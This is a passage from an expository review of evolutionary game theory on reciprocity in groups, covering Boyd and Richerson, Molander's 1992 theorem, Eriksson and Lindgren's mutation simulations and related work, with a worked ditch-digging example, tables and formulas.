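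### From "quite small" to a limit of about ten

The blog post *The role of reciprocity* quotes the 1988 paper's conclusion: "Reciprocity is likely to evolve only when reciprocating groups are quite small." The conclusion gave no number, but later writers did. Henrich and Boyd gave a figure of about ten, and the same post quotes Peter Turchin, who studies the history of large societies, as writing that reciprocal altruism starts to break down once groups have more than five to ten members.

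The share of the population that strict players need rises steadily with group size, with no jump at ten. The size at which it becomes prohibitive depends on the payoffs and the length of the game. If the limit is set where strict players would need half the population, then with b = 1.5 and c = 1 it is about four members for games that last 10 rounds on average, seven for 100 rounds and ten for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in length raises the limit by about three members. A limit of around ten is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb for very long games, but generous for shorter ones.

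The rule is also now used to claim more than the calculation supports. Henrich and Boyd describe cooperation based only on reciprocity and kinship as virtually impossible "to evolve or maintain" in groups of 100 or 1,000. The difficulty of evolving it follows from p* and r^(n − 1), but the difficulty of maintaining it does not, since strict players who make no mistakes can keep defectors out of groups of any size. One could defend the claim about maintaining cooperation by arguing that mistakes soon end it in a large strict group, or that tolerant players coexist with defectors only under narrow conditions. But these are separate arguments that depend on how often people make mistakes and which strategies they use.

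By 2010, researchers generally agreed that reciprocity can evolve between two individuals but is unlikely to evolve in sizable groups. *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"* traces this consensus to models in which players must cooperate either fully or not at all, and examines what happens if they can vary how much they contribute.

Lehmann, Powers and van Schaik (2022), in *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies*, reject the idea that reciprocity works only in small groups, and name the 1988 paper as one source of that idea. They rely on the folk theorems, results about repeated games that theorists began to develop in the 1950s. In a group of any size, full cooperation can be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone, if players care enough about the future, know enough about what the others have done and cannot tell when the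 game will end.

Boyd and Richerson's strict strategy is an example of such an equilibrium, so the two sides largely agree on persistence. They differ on how a population reaches that equilibrium. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, and Lehmann and colleagues accept that the folk theorems do not predict which one a society will reach. They regard choosing among equilibria as the main problem a society has to solve, and point out that people can recognise this problem, talk about it and deliberately set up rules.

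Mutants in the 1988 model cannot arrange to appear together, but people can agree in advance to cooperate. Ten neighbours can meet and agree to dig, and to stop if anyone defects, without needing 64 per cent of the wider population to share their strategy. They still need enough trust to risk the first round, and a way of noticing who has stopped. The formula for p* is therefore a better guide to the origins of reciprocity, among animals or early humans who could not make agreements, than to what people can organise today.

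### Cooperation between pairs in a large group

The blog post's objection, that most reciprocity is between pairs of people, depends on each person having many such relationships. The post suggests that each person has about Dunbar's number of them, which is the number of relationships a person can keep up, usually estimated at around 150. Large brains let people keep track of them all, and the overlapping networks can span a company, a charity or a government.

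Joshi's n-person game helps show why pairs make such a difference. Each player's payoff is the average of what that player would earn in separate two-person games with each of the others, making the same move in every game. The linear public goods game has the same structure. A neighbour who digs loses 2 hours, after counting his own share of the benefit, and gives 3 hours to each of the other three. He could produce the same result by doing each of them a separate favour that takes him 40 minutes and saves them 3 hours.

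If people exchanged favours separately, everyone could play tit for tat in pairs and withdraw help only from defectors. If the relationships lasted ten years on average, tit for tat would spread among defectors once it reached 3 per cent of the population. Strict players sharing a ditch would need to reach 32 per cent. In groups of ten with the same P, tit for tat in pairs would still need 3 per cent, while strict players acting as a group would need 68 per cent.

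So the objection holds wherever people can direct their help at particular individuals. They can do this in much of everyday life, including with meals, loans, childcare and advice. Richerson and Boyd's example of unreturned dinner invitations is one such case. This kind of reciprocity can be common even in a village of several hundred people.

Pairwise reciprocity does not work for the ditch. When one neighbour digs, he drains the whole meadow and cannot leave the defector's part under water. Clean air and defence against a common enemy are similar. Even many good pairwise relationships do not by themselves give anyone a reason to contribute to goods like these.

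Lehmann and colleagues describe arrangements that turn some of these large interactions into smaller ones. Societies divide into nested groups, such as villages within regions or departments within companies, and people deal directly mostly with others in the lowest-level group, where they know what the others have done. People can also reciprocate with an organisation. A taxpayer, for instance, deals with the state and does not have to watch every other taxpayer. These arrangements reduce the number of people whose behaviour each player must follow, but someone has to create the organisation and make sure it meets its obligations.

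Neighbours could also refuse private favours to anyone who doesn't help dig the ditch. If borrowing a tractor saves a man 3 hours a year, losing access to it would outweigh the 2 hours he gains by not digging. But the neighbour who refuses to lend it gives up whatever he would have received in return, while everyone benefits if the defector starts digging again, so each neighbour would prefer that someone else refuse.

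## 1992: Molander on mixtures of cooperators and free riders

Joshi, and Boyd and Richerson, had shown that tolerant reciprocators end up sharing a population with defectors. They left open how much tolerance would evolve if every threshold were available. Per Molander took up that question in 1992 and found that selection can lead either to full cooperation or to a mixture of conditional cooperators and free riders, but that only the mixture is evolutionarily stable. Spontaneous cooperation therefore looked less likely than "much of the recent literature seems to indicate".

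### Two possible outcomes

The theorem covers general payoffs, not just those of the linear game. Eriksson and Lindgren restate it for games that never end, in which a strategy's fitness is its average payoff per round.

Let k be the smallest number of cooperating partners that makes cooperation better than universal defection:

V(C|k − 1) < V(D|0) < V(C|k).

In the meadow, k is 1. A neighbour who digs alone loses 2 hours, and one who digs with a single partner gains 1 hour, more than the 0 hours everyone gets when nobody digs.

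If k lies between 1 and n − 2, the population can settle in either of two states. One is a mixture of s_k and permanent defectors, which is evolutionarily stable. The other is a mixture of cooperating strategies, from s_0 to s_(n-1), in which everybody cooperates and enough players are intolerant to keep defectors out. This second state is not evolutionarily stable, because all cooperators earn the same in it and selection does not remove a new cooperating strategy. If k is n − 1, only the second state is possible.

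On the scale where full cooperation pays 1 and lone cooperation pays 0, a cooperator with k cooperating partners earns k/(n − 1). The condition on k then becomes

(k − 1)/(n − 1) < P < k/(n − 1).

For groups of four this divides the possible values of P into three intervals:

| P | Evolutionarily stable mixture | Is full cooperation also possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | s_1 and s_4 | yes |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | s_2 and s_4 | yes |
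| 2/3 to 1 | none | yes, and it is the only outcome |

The state a population reaches can depend on which mutant appears first. Suppose all the neighbours in the meadow are defectors and their groups last forever. If the first mutant plays the strict strategy s_3, it gains 7 hours a year in the rare groups where all its partners are strict, and 0 in all others. It never does worse than a defector, so it spreads until everybody digs. If the first mutant plays s_1, the population settles into a mixture of s_1 and s_4 that no later mutant can displace.

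Full cooperation has no such protection. Neutral drift can make unconditional cooperators common enough for defectors to return, and the population may then end up in the mixture. Selection alone never returns it to full cooperation. This asymmetry supports Molander's pessimism better than the mere existence of the mixture does.

### Why selection favours tolerance

The next table shows why the mixture in the meadow resists every other threshold strategy. It gives the hours a player gains each year once the group has settled down, depending on how many of the three partners play s_1 while the others defect. The last column uses the stable mixture's figure of 30 per cent of the population playing s_1.

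| Strategy | No s_1 partners | One | Two | Three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s_0 | −2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 0.7 |
| s_1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 1.4 |
| s_2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 1.0 |
| s_3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 1.35 |
| s_4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 1.4 |

An unconditional cooperator does as well as an s_1 player until it is alone, and then it keeps digging at a loss. An s_2 player stops digging when it has only one partner, although two people digging would each gain an hour. With two s_1 partners, the strict player stops digging and benefits from their work, as a defector would, but with three it digs and so misses the 9 hours that a defector would get.

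The same reasoning works for any group size. In a mixture of s_k and defectors, a stricter mutant earns the same as a defector when too few partners cooperate to meet its threshold, and less when enough do. It therefore earns less on average than the residents, which explains why Joshi's stricter mutants kept failing in games with a constant chance of continuing.

Selection also works against mixtures whose cooperators are stricter than necessary. In an endless game, s_2 and s_4 can coexist in the meadow, with 86 per cent of the population playing s_2 and an average gain of 5.7 hours a year. An s_1 mutant does exactly as well as an s_2 player in any group without a second s_1 player. But when two s_1 players meet two defectors, they keep digging and each gains an hour a year, whereas two s_2 players would stop. If s_1, s_2 and s_4 are the only strategies present, s_1 slowly replaces s_2,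 and the defectors multiply because they can now exploit groups with only two diggers. The average gain falls from 5.7 hours a year to 1.4.

Each step benefits the players who take it. Two people who can gain by working together have no reason to stop just because two others are idle. But a population of such people supports many idlers, so most groups contain too few workers to achieve much.

Players grow more tolerant of free riders only until they are willing to cooperate with as few as k partners. Players who would continue cooperating with fewer than k sometimes do so, and then earn less than they would if everyone defected.

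### Working out the mixture

Let x be the share of the population that plays s_k, and m_j the chance that exactly j of a player's n − 1 partners do. The conditional cooperators and the defectors earn the same when

m_k · [V(C|k) − V(D|0)] = Σ m_j · [V(D|j) − V(C|j)], summed over j from k + 1 to n − 1.

This is the earlier equation for tolerant reciprocators without the first-round cost. The left side is the gain from keeping a group going, and the right side is the cost of cooperating in groups that would have kept going anyway.

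The equation has exactly one solution whenever V(C|k) is greater than V(D|0) and k is at most n − 2. Dividing both sides by m_k makes the left side a fixed positive number. On the right, each m_j/m_k is a constant times [x/(1 − x)]^(j − k), so the sum rises steadily from zero, without limit, as x goes from 0 to 1. It therefore equals the left side at exactly one value of x. Below that value the conditional cooperators do better, and above it the defectors do, so selection pushes the population towards it from both sides.

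Groups of three are simple enough to solve by hand. Take P = 0.25 and T = 1.2. One cooperating partner gives a cooperator 0.5, which is more than P, so k is 1. A player has exactly one s_1 partner with probability 2x(1 − x), and being a conditional cooperator is then worth 1/2 − P more than being a defector. With probability x² both partners play s_1, and defecting is worth T − 1 more. Setting the two equal gives

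2x(1 − x)(1/2 − P) = x²(T − 1),

and therefore

x = (1 − 2P)/(T − 2P) = 0.5/0.7, or about 71 per cent.

A defector earns T when both partners play s_1 and P otherwise, so everyone's average payoff is P + x²(T − P) = 0.73. All three players cooperate in about 36 per cent of groups, two cooperate and one free rides in 44 per cent, and nobody cooperates in the remaining 20 per cent.

Eriksson and Lindgren plotted the equilibrium payoff against P for groups of two to ten, with T at 1.2. Solving their equations at P = 0.25 gives these values:

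| Group size | k | Share of conditional cooperators | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 71% | 0.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 26% | 0.36 |
| 6 | 2 | 35% | 0.39 |
| 7 | 2 | 19% | 0.29 |
| 8 | 2 | 8% | 0.26 |
| 10 | 3 | 17% | 0.27 |
| 50 | 13 | 2% | 0.25 |

Cooperation declines as groups grow, but not smoothly. Groups of six do slightly better than groups of four, and groups of ten slightly better than groups of eight, because k has to be a whole number. In a group of four, a single partner makes cooperation just worthwhile, since it yields 0.33 against 0.25. In a group of six, a single partner is not enough, so the conditional cooperators demand two, which makes them harder to exploit.

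Groups of five and nine are missing because P = 0.25, the payoff when everyone defects, falls exactly on a boundary for those sizes. Near such a boundary, a small change in the payoffs has a large effect. In groups of five with P at 0.24, one cooperating partner is barely enough to sustain cooperation. Conditional cooperators make up 3 per cent of the population, and the average payoff is 0.24. If P rises to 0.26, cooperation requires two cooperating partners. Conditional cooperators then make up 56 per cent of the population, and the average payoff more than doubles to 0.57.

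So we cannot infer the effect of group size on cooperation by comparing two neighbouring sizes. We also should not expect the same jumps in real groups, where variation in costs and benefits would blur a boundary. Selection is also very weak near a boundary, and Eriksson and Lindgren later made this one of their main objections to treating mutations as rare.

### Why two players differ from three

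In a group of two, the only conditional strategy is s_1, tit for tat. It is strict, meaning that it tolerates no defectors, because a player's one partner is the whole rest of the group. If a pair gains from cooperating at all, k is 1, which equals n − 1. A mixture with defectors is therefore impossible, and full cooperation is the only outcome for every value of P.

With three players, a conditional cooperator can tolerate one free rider and still have a partner who cooperates. If P is below 1/2, cooperating with that one partner is worthwhile, so free riders can establish themselves. Cooperators need both partners only when P is above 1/2, and then a single defection leaves nobody with a reason to continue.

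In general, full cooperation is the only outcome when P is above (n − 2)/(n − 1). These values make up 1/(n − 1) of the range of P, which is the whole range for pairs, half of it for groups of three and a ninth for groups of ten.

These fractions depend on the scale, however. In the linear game the condition for full cooperation to be the only outcome is

b/c < n/(n − 1),

while the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma for any b/c between 1 and n. On that scale, the cooperative interval covers a quarter of the range for groups of three and only one part in 81 for groups of ten. Neither figure is the probability that a real group will cooperate, since nothing implies that all values of P, or of b/c, are equally common.

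The interval also lies where players gain least from cooperation. With ten players and P above 8/9, each player gets 1 if everyone cooperates and almost 0.9 if everyone defects. For P to be this high, an act that takes the cooperator 5 hours must save the group less than 5 hours and 34 minutes in all. If it saves more, cooperation is still worthwhile with one free rider, and the theorem allows a stable mixture.

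### What happens in large groups

As n grows, the average payoff in the stable mixture approaches P, the payoff when everybody defects. Eriksson and Lindgren also show that the share of conditional cooperators falls roughly as 1/n.

Both results follow from how selection sets the threshold. A cooperator with exactly k cooperating partners earns more than P, but by less than 1/(n − 1), because with one fewer it would earn less than P. In a group of fifty with P at 0.25, k is 13, and a cooperator with thirteen cooperating partners earns 0.265. Such a small gain can balance only very little free riding, so conditional cooperators must be rare.

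At the same time, the number of like-minded partners a conditional cooperator needs keeps rising. In the group of fifty, it needs thirteen but has only about one on average. The chance of having thirteen or more is less than one in ten billion. The population is evolutionarily stable and contains conditional cooperators, but almost none of them cooperate beyond the first round.

In 2006, Eriksson and Lindgren suggested that this decline led Molander, as well as Boyd and Richerson, to conclude that selection works against cooperation in larger groups. That describes Molander's argument well, but Boyd and Richerson relied at least as much on the difficulty of getting cooperation started, which does not arise in an endless game.

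The table for P = 0.25 holds P and T constant, so the benefit of each act has to grow with the size of the group. If b and c stay at 12 and 5 hours instead, full cooperation yields 7 hours a year at every size. The stable mixture yields 5.9 hours in groups of three, 1.4 in groups of four, 2.4 in groups of five and about 5 minutes in groups of ten, so the decline is again uneven.

### Mistakes can protect tolerant cooperators

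Molander's conclusion that only the mixtures are evolutionarily stable depends on players never making mistakes. Choi and Huhh (2021), in *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game*, studied the same threshold strategies in the linear game, but let cooperators sometimes fail to contribute by accident. Games in their model are long but finite, and fitness depends on the total payoff.

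In a population of strict players, more tolerant players do equally well unless someone makes a mistake. After an accidental defection, the strict players stop cooperating, while a tolerant one cooperates for another round and earns less as a result. Mistakes can have the same effect in pairs.

In a tolerant population, mistakes can remove a defector's advantage. Suppose that all the neighbours play s_2, so that they put up with one idle neighbour, and that groups last 20 years on average. Without mistakes, each resident gains 140 hours in all and a rare defector gains 180. Now suppose that each digger accidentally fails to turn up one year in a hundred. A group of four s_2 players survives a single absence, but a group that contains a defector is already putting up with one idle neighbour, so the first absence ends the digging. Under Choi and Huhh's formulas, which count nothing after cooperation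 has broken down, a resident then gains 137 hours and a defector only 114. The defector loses its advantage once the rate of accidental absences exceeds about half a per cent.

Choi and Huhh prove that every conditional threshold from s_1 to s_(n-1) can be evolutionarily stable if the game is long enough and mistakes are neither too rare nor too common. More tolerant strategies can survive a higher rate of mistakes, but they also need one, since more accidents must happen before one extra defector makes a difference.

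This is a serious qualification of the 1992 result, and it applies to games that are long but finite. In an endless game, accidents of this kind would eventually end cooperation in every group for good, because threshold players never resume it once it has collapsed. The average payoff would then be P whatever the strategies. Mistakes also don't help conditional cooperators become common in the first place.

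### What changes when games end

In a finite game, rare conditional cooperators can't enter a population of defectors because of the payoff they lose by cooperating in the first round. In an endless game, one bad round doesn't affect the average payoff, so a rare conditional cooperator ties with the defectors in nearly every group and does better in the few groups with enough other conditional cooperators. Conditional cooperators can therefore enter a population of defectors however rare they are at first.

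Universal defection is therefore unstable in endless games. Finite games have the starting barrier, but if they last long enough, cooperators and free riders can still coexist as Molander described. Van Segbroeck, Pacheco and colleagues (2012) studied another repeated n-person Prisoner's Dilemma and also found that reciprocators have to pass a starting barrier and can then coexist with defectors.

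How long the game must last for conditional cooperators and free riders to coexist depends heavily on group size and payoffs. In the meadow, s_1 and s_4 can coexist if groups last at least 11 years on average. In groups of ten with b at 1.5 and c at 1, cooperation is worthwhile once six partners cooperate, and the theorem's stable mixture consists of s_6 and s_10, with 12 per cent of the population playing s_6. But a conditional cooperator in that mixture has six partners who also play s_6 only about once in 6,700 groups, and then gains just 0.05 a round. The game must last more than 1.6 million rounds on average for such gains to make up for the 0.85 it loses in the first round. With fewer rounds, no mixture of these two strategies can persist.

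For such a group, the infinitely repeated game poorly approximates even the longest real relationships. Eriksson and Lindgren say the main limitation of their study is its assumption that groups persist for a very long time. They assume this to simplify the payoffs and concentrate on mutation.

The length of the game also affects which mixture wins. In the meadow population of s_2 and s_4, s_1 can invade if games never end. But if groups last 20 years, an s_1 mutant with one s_2 partner and two defectors keeps digging for a year after its partner has stopped, and loses 2 hours. While s_1 is rare, this happens far more often than meeting another s_1 player, so the mutant does better than s_2 only once s_1 makes up roughly a tenth of the population. Below that share, selection removes s_1, and the proportion of diggers stays at about 86 per cent rather than falling as the population becomes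 more tolerant.

A finite game therefore makes cooperation harder to start than an endless one does, but it can also preserve a fairly strict and productive mixture that an endless game would destroy.

Eriksson and Lindgren offer another reading of their model, in which the players negotiate binding contracts before a single-round game instead of playing forever. In the meadow, each neighbour would announce how many others must dig for him to dig too. Those whose conditions are not met withdraw, which may cause others to withdraw, until everyone still willing is satisfied. Digging starts only then, and negotiating does not reduce anyone's payoff, so there is no losing first round and the theorem applies as it stands. It would then be a result about conditional pledges rather than reciprocity, and the neighbours would need some way to enforce the pledges.

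Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012), in *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators*, also assumed endless games but replaced fixed thresholds with probabilities. They started from a laboratory experiment in which a large minority of people almost always defected, a few almost always cooperated, and the rest responded to what had happened before. These conditional cooperators were more likely to cooperate if they had just cooperated. After cooperating, they were also more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. All three types earned about the same, as they would in a population whose mix of types was not changing.

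Grujić and colleagues used the model to ask whether selection could maintain such a population. Because every player sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects, a group can recover from a run of defections, unlike a group of threshold players. For groups of two, three and four, they found a state in which all three types coexist. Fewer starting populations led to this state as groups grew (its basin of attraction shrank). They found no such state for groups of five, and proved that none exists as group size grows without limit.

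The result concerns the coexistence of three types, so it does not rule out a mixture of only conditional cooperators and defectors in larger groups. But it shows that the problem with group size also arises when players do not stop cooperating abruptly at a threshold.

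## 2004 to 2006: Eriksson and Lindgren test the assumption of rare mutations

Molander's theorem describes where a population ends up if selection deals with each mutant before the next one appears, but not how long that takes. Anders Eriksson and Kristian Lindgren, of Chalmers University of Technology, calculated that time in a paper posted in 2004 and published in 2005. For some payoffs it is so long that they called the assumption of rare mutations unreasonable. They then simulated the same endless game with a steady supply of mutants, and found ranges of payoffs in which the population cooperated far more than the theorem predicts.

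### How fast a population returns to its stable mixture

In the theorem's mixture of s_k and permanent defectors, conditional cooperators gain from cooperating only when exactly k of their partners are also conditional cooperators. They then earn k/(n − 1) instead of P. As P rises towards k/(n − 1), this gain shrinks to zero and conditional cooperators become rare. Almost every group then ends in universal defection, where everyone earns P, so selection is very weak.

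Eriksson and Lindgren measured the speed of selection with eigenvalues. If a few extra defectors push the population slightly away from its stable mixture, the gap between the actual shares and the stable ones is multiplied by 1 + λ in each generation, where λ is the eigenvalue for that disturbance. With λ at −0.1, the gap shrinks by a tenth every generation. When λ is negative but close to zero, the gap takes about −(ln 2)/λ generations to halve, which is about 7,000 generations for a λ of −0.0001. With λ at zero, the gap never closes. A mixture has several eigenvalues, one for each independent way of disturbing it, and the one closest to zero determines how long a full recovery takes.

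For groups of four, Eriksson and Lindgren calculated the eigenvalues for P between 0 and 1/3, where the stable mixture consists of s_1 and s_4. The recovery time grows without limit as P approaches 1/3. The next table gives worked examples from their equations, with T at 1.2 and a tenth of the population replaced in each generation:

| P | Share playing s_1 | Generations for a surplus of defectors to halve | Generations for the share of strict mutants to halve |
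|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 50% | 32 | 140 |
| 0.25 | 26% | 64 | 730 |
| 0.32 | 5% | 1,190 | 81,000 |
| 0.33 | 1.3% | 17,400 | 4.7 million |

Strict mutants, which play s_3, last longest because they do worse than a defector only when all three partners play s_1, which happens in about one group in 400,000 at P = 0.33. Selection stays strong against unconditional cooperators, who keep cooperating when no one else does, and their share halves every seven generations even at P = 0.33.

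In a population of a million, if one offspring in 10,000 mutates, ten mutants appear in each generation and two of them are strict. If selection needs millions of generations to halve the number of strict mutants, it cannot eliminate one before the next appears.

Larger groups make the problem worse. There is a boundary at every k/(n − 1) for k from 1 to n − 2, so groups of three have one boundary, groups of four have two and groups of ten have eight. The more boundaries there are, the more likely a given value of P is to lie close to a boundary. Selection against strict mutants between the boundaries also weakens, because conditional cooperators are rarer when groups are large and a strict player has more partners. In the stable mixture for groups of ten with P at 0.25, a strict mutant does worse than a defector only when all nine of its partners are conditional cooperators, which happens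 in about one group in ten million.

### Selection with a steady supply of mutants

To include mutation, Eriksson and Lindgren added a term to the replicator equation:

x_i′ = x_i + δ(f_i/f̄ − 1)x_i + δμ(1/(n + 1) − x_i f_i/f̄).

The shares x_i and x_i′ and the payoffs f_i and f̄ have the same meaning as before. δ is the fraction of the population replaced in each generation, which is 0.1 in all their simulations. The mutation rate μ is the probability that an offspring mutates, and a mutant is equally likely to play any of the n + 1 threshold strategies. In the last bracket, 1/(n + 1) stands for the mutants that join strategy i, and x_i f_i/f̄ for the mutant offspring of i players. The equation uses expected numbers of mutants, so it suits large populations.

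Because μ is small, the last term matters only where the strategies earn almost the same. In groups of four with T = 1.2 and μ = 10^-4, mutation adds two strict players per million members of the population in each generation. At P = 0.25, selection removes about one in a thousand of the strict players per generation, so their share levels off at 0.2 per cent. They would need a share of about 6 per cent to meet enough willing partners to earn more than defectors, so the theorem's mixture survives.

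At P = 0.32, selection removes fewer than one strict player in 100,000 per generation. Strict players also need a share of only 1.3 per cent to outperform defectors, because so few s_1 players are left for defectors to exploit. Mutation alone brings strict players to that share in about 6,400 generations, after which selection favours them. The mixture is still evolutionarily stable in the formal sense, since selection removes strict mutants when they are rare enough, but mutation eventually makes them too common for that.

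Simulating this in larger groups required a faster way to calculate payoffs. Listing every possible combination of strategies takes 625 terms for groups of four and nearly 26 billion for groups of ten. Eriksson and Lindgren noticed that payoffs depend only on how many players are still cooperating once the group has settled. That number is the largest i for which exactly i players have thresholds below i and nobody has a threshold of exactly i. For example, in the group with thresholds 1, 2, 2 and 4, three players have thresholds below 3 and none has a threshold of 3, so three people keep digging. Eriksson and Lindgren used this rule to build up the probability of each outcome step by step, storing the intermediate results. The number of operations then grows only as the fourth power of n, reaching roughly 10,000 for groups of ten.

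### Groups of four from two starting points

The first simulations covered the whole range of P and T for groups of four, with μ at 10^-4 and a population that began as all defectors. Cooperation was high over much of the range. Payoffs were much lower in two regions, where the population settled into the theorem's mixtures, s_1 with s_4 and s_2 with s_4. If mutations were infinitely rare, these regions would cover all values of P from 0 to 1/3 and from 1/3 to 2/3. In the simulations they were smaller, and a ridge of high cooperation separated them. On parts of this ridge the population settled into a mixture of every strategy except permanent defection, and on other parts it oscillated between cooperation and defection.

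When Eriksson and Lindgren started the population with only strict players, cooperation survived over most of the payoff range. Strict players dominated most of the region where s_2 and s_4 had coexisted and took over parts of the s_1 and s_4 region. So the same payoffs and mutation rate can sustain either widespread cooperation or widespread free riding, depending on the population's history.

Mutation also protected full cooperation when P is above 2/3. Without mutation, neutral drift could let defectors return, but the cooperative population was stable in the simulations. Mutation keeps a few defectors in the population, which gives strict players a small advantage over tolerant ones. When a group contains one defector, three tolerant players who keep cooperating earn 2/3 each, less than the P they would get if everyone defected. In Choi and Huhh's finite games, accidental defections protect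 strict players from more tolerant ones in much the same way.

### The cycle in groups of six

For groups of six, Eriksson and Lindgren set T at 1.6 and compared mutation rates of 10^-5, 10^-4 and 10^-3. The boundaries between intervals of P are at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. At the lower end and in the middle of each interval, the population settled into Molander's mixture. Towards the upper end, where the conditional cooperators in that mixture become scarce, the population either reached a stable state with three or more strategies or went through a regular cycle. Average payoffs were higher in both cases, and these outcomes occurred over a larger part of each interval when the mutation rate was higher.

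They followed one cycle in detail, at P = 0.33 and μ = 10^-4. The theorem predicts a mixture of 12 per cent s_2 players and 88 per cent defectors, with an average payoff of 0.34. In the simulation, the population came close to this mixture only for short periods and cooperated most of the time.

During the long cooperative phase, there are almost no defectors, and all the cooperating strategies earn close to 1. Selection between them is therefore weak. Mutation keeps producing every threshold at the same rate, so tolerant players slowly accumulate in a population that was once mostly strict, at first with no visible effect.

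It does change what a defector can earn. In a population of strict players, a lone defector gets only P, or 0.33. If all six cooperating strategies were equally common, it would get 1.15 on average, more than the cooperators' 1. At some point before the mixture becomes that even, defectors begin to do better than everyone else and multiply quickly.

Permanent defectors then dominate, and the population approaches the mixture of s_2 and s_6. But few cooperators are left to exploit. Strict players lose little in groups with defectors and gain much in groups without them, so their share begins to grow at the defectors' expense. In a second sharp change, s_5 and s_2 increase, defectors fall back to a very low level, and the next cooperative phase begins.

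A full cycle lasts on the order of 1/(δμ) generations, or 100,000 at these settings, because tolerant mutants build up slowly. The collapse and recovery take only a few hundred generations. If strategies are inherited genetically and a human generation is 25 years, one cycle would last about 2.5 million years, and payoffs and group sizes are very unlikely to stay the same for that long. Strategies that people copy from one another could change much faster.

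Other researchers found similar cycles in the two-player game. In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, also from 2005, finite populations moved from permanent defection to tit for tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. In *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) gave tit for tat a small cost because it is more complicated than always making the same move. Defectors took over completely without mutation, but stable cycles could appear even if mutation only turned one of the three strategies into one other. Each of the six possible directions of mutation could produce cycles, though only for certain combinations of mutation rate and cost.

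In the two-player cycles, unconditional cooperators spread only if tit for tat carries a payoff penalty. Eriksson and Lindgren's model has no such penalty for conditional strategies, and mutation alone makes the cooperators more tolerant.

### From groups of three to groups of ten

To isolate the effect of group size, Eriksson and Lindgren simulated groups of three, five, seven and ten at a much lower mutation rate, 10^-7, with T at 1.2. In groups of three, the results were indistinguishable from Molander's. In larger groups, cooperation was unexpectedly high over more and wider ranges of P. Only the range above (n − 2)/(n − 1), where the theorem already guarantees full cooperation, shrinks as groups grow.

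Larger groups can therefore cooperate either more or less than smaller ones. At P = 0.6, groups of three reach full cooperation, but groups of five can settle into a stable mixture of s_3 and s_5 with an average payoff of 0.79. At P = 0.24, groups of five may cooperate more than groups of three. Groups of three have a stable mixture with an average payoff of 0.74. For groups of five the theorem predicts an average payoff of only 0.24, but by the same calculation as for groups of four, strict mutants break up the mixture it predicts even when only one offspring in ten million mutates. The mutants need more than four million generations to become common enough to do this, so a result that appears at a very low mutation rate may also take an extremely long time.

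These comparisons, like the table for Molander's mixtures, hold P and T fixed rather than b and c.

The simulations weaken the claim that reciprocity always declines with group size, but they don't overturn it, because Molander's mixtures remain stable for much of each interval and contain less cooperation in large groups. Eriksson and Lindgren showed that knowing which populations are evolutionarily stable is not enough to predict the long-run level of cooperation.

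### Random selection in finite populations

The equation with mutation describes a population so large that chance averages out. In 2006, Eriksson and Lindgren returned to the cycle in groups of six and replaced the expected numbers with random ones in two ways. First, they drew the number of mutants at random in each generation but left selection unchanged. In a population of 10,000, the cycle looked almost the same, with a little noise.

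They then made selection random too. A strategy's payoff now determined only how many offspring its players had on average, and the next generation was a random sample of all the offspring. With 10^8 players, the cycle was essentially unchanged. With 10^6, long periods of cooperation still alternated with short invasions by defectors, but the cycles varied in length. With 10^4, the regular cycle disappeared, and the population switched between irregular cycles and calmer periods in which three or more strategies coexisted.

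Random selection has a much larger effect because it involves every player who reproduces, whereas random mutation involves only the few offspring that mutate. Eriksson and Lindgren compared the variance that each adds to a strategy's share in one generation:

selection: δx_i(1 − x_i)/N, and mutation: δμx_i/((n + 1)N),

where N is the number of players in the population. Suppose that half of 10,000 players use a certain strategy. Random selection typically changes their number by about 16 in one generation, while random mutation changes it by less than a tenth of a player. For random selection to cause fluctuations as small as those that random mutation causes among 10,000 players, the population would need to contain several hundred million.

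The selection formula also suggests why the cycle fails at around 10,000 players. Among cooperators who earn the same, random selection reshuffles the strategies over roughly N/δ generations, while mutation makes them more tolerant over roughly 1/(δμ) generations. With 10,000 players and μ = 10^-4, both take about 100,000 generations, so the strategies no longer drift in a predictable direction. With a million players, random selection takes a hundred times longer, so mutation usually makes the strategies more tolerant first.

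To explain the calmer periods, Eriksson and Lindgren suggested that the equation without random effects may have stable states that attract only populations very close to them. Chance may push a small population into one of these states and later out again. They had not yet tested this idea.

Chance can also produce cycles where there would otherwise be none. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, studied the two-player game with unconditional cooperators, permanent defectors and tit for tat players. At the mutation rates they chose, an infinite population would spiral in towards a steady state, but random fluctuations kept a finite population oscillating. The oscillations are largest when the real part of the relevant eigenvalue is close to zero, because disturbances then fade slowly and new ones add to them. In populations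 of up to about 10,000, the oscillations can be as large as the strategies' shares of the population.

The benefit of mutation may also depend on population size. In the simulations of direct reciprocity in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), more mutation favoured cooperation in large populations but not in small ones. In the large populations, cooperation collapsed once mutation rose past a certain point.

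### Endless games, equal groups and equally likely mutants

This result depends heavily on the assumption that games are endless, which Eriksson and Lindgren named as their main limitation. A strict mutant is nearly indistinguishable from a defector only if its losses in the first round don't count. Consider groups of four at P = 0.32 that play 100 rounds on average. In a population of defectors, a strict mutant earns nothing in the first round and P in every later one, so its total is 1 per cent lower than a defector's. This disadvantage is more than a hundred times larger than in the endless game. With μ at 10^-4, mutation and selection would hold strict players at about 0.2 per cent of the population, but they would need 16 per cent to spread. Mutation therefore could not lead to cooperation the way it does in the endless game, unless the players made binding pledges instead of repeating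 the game.

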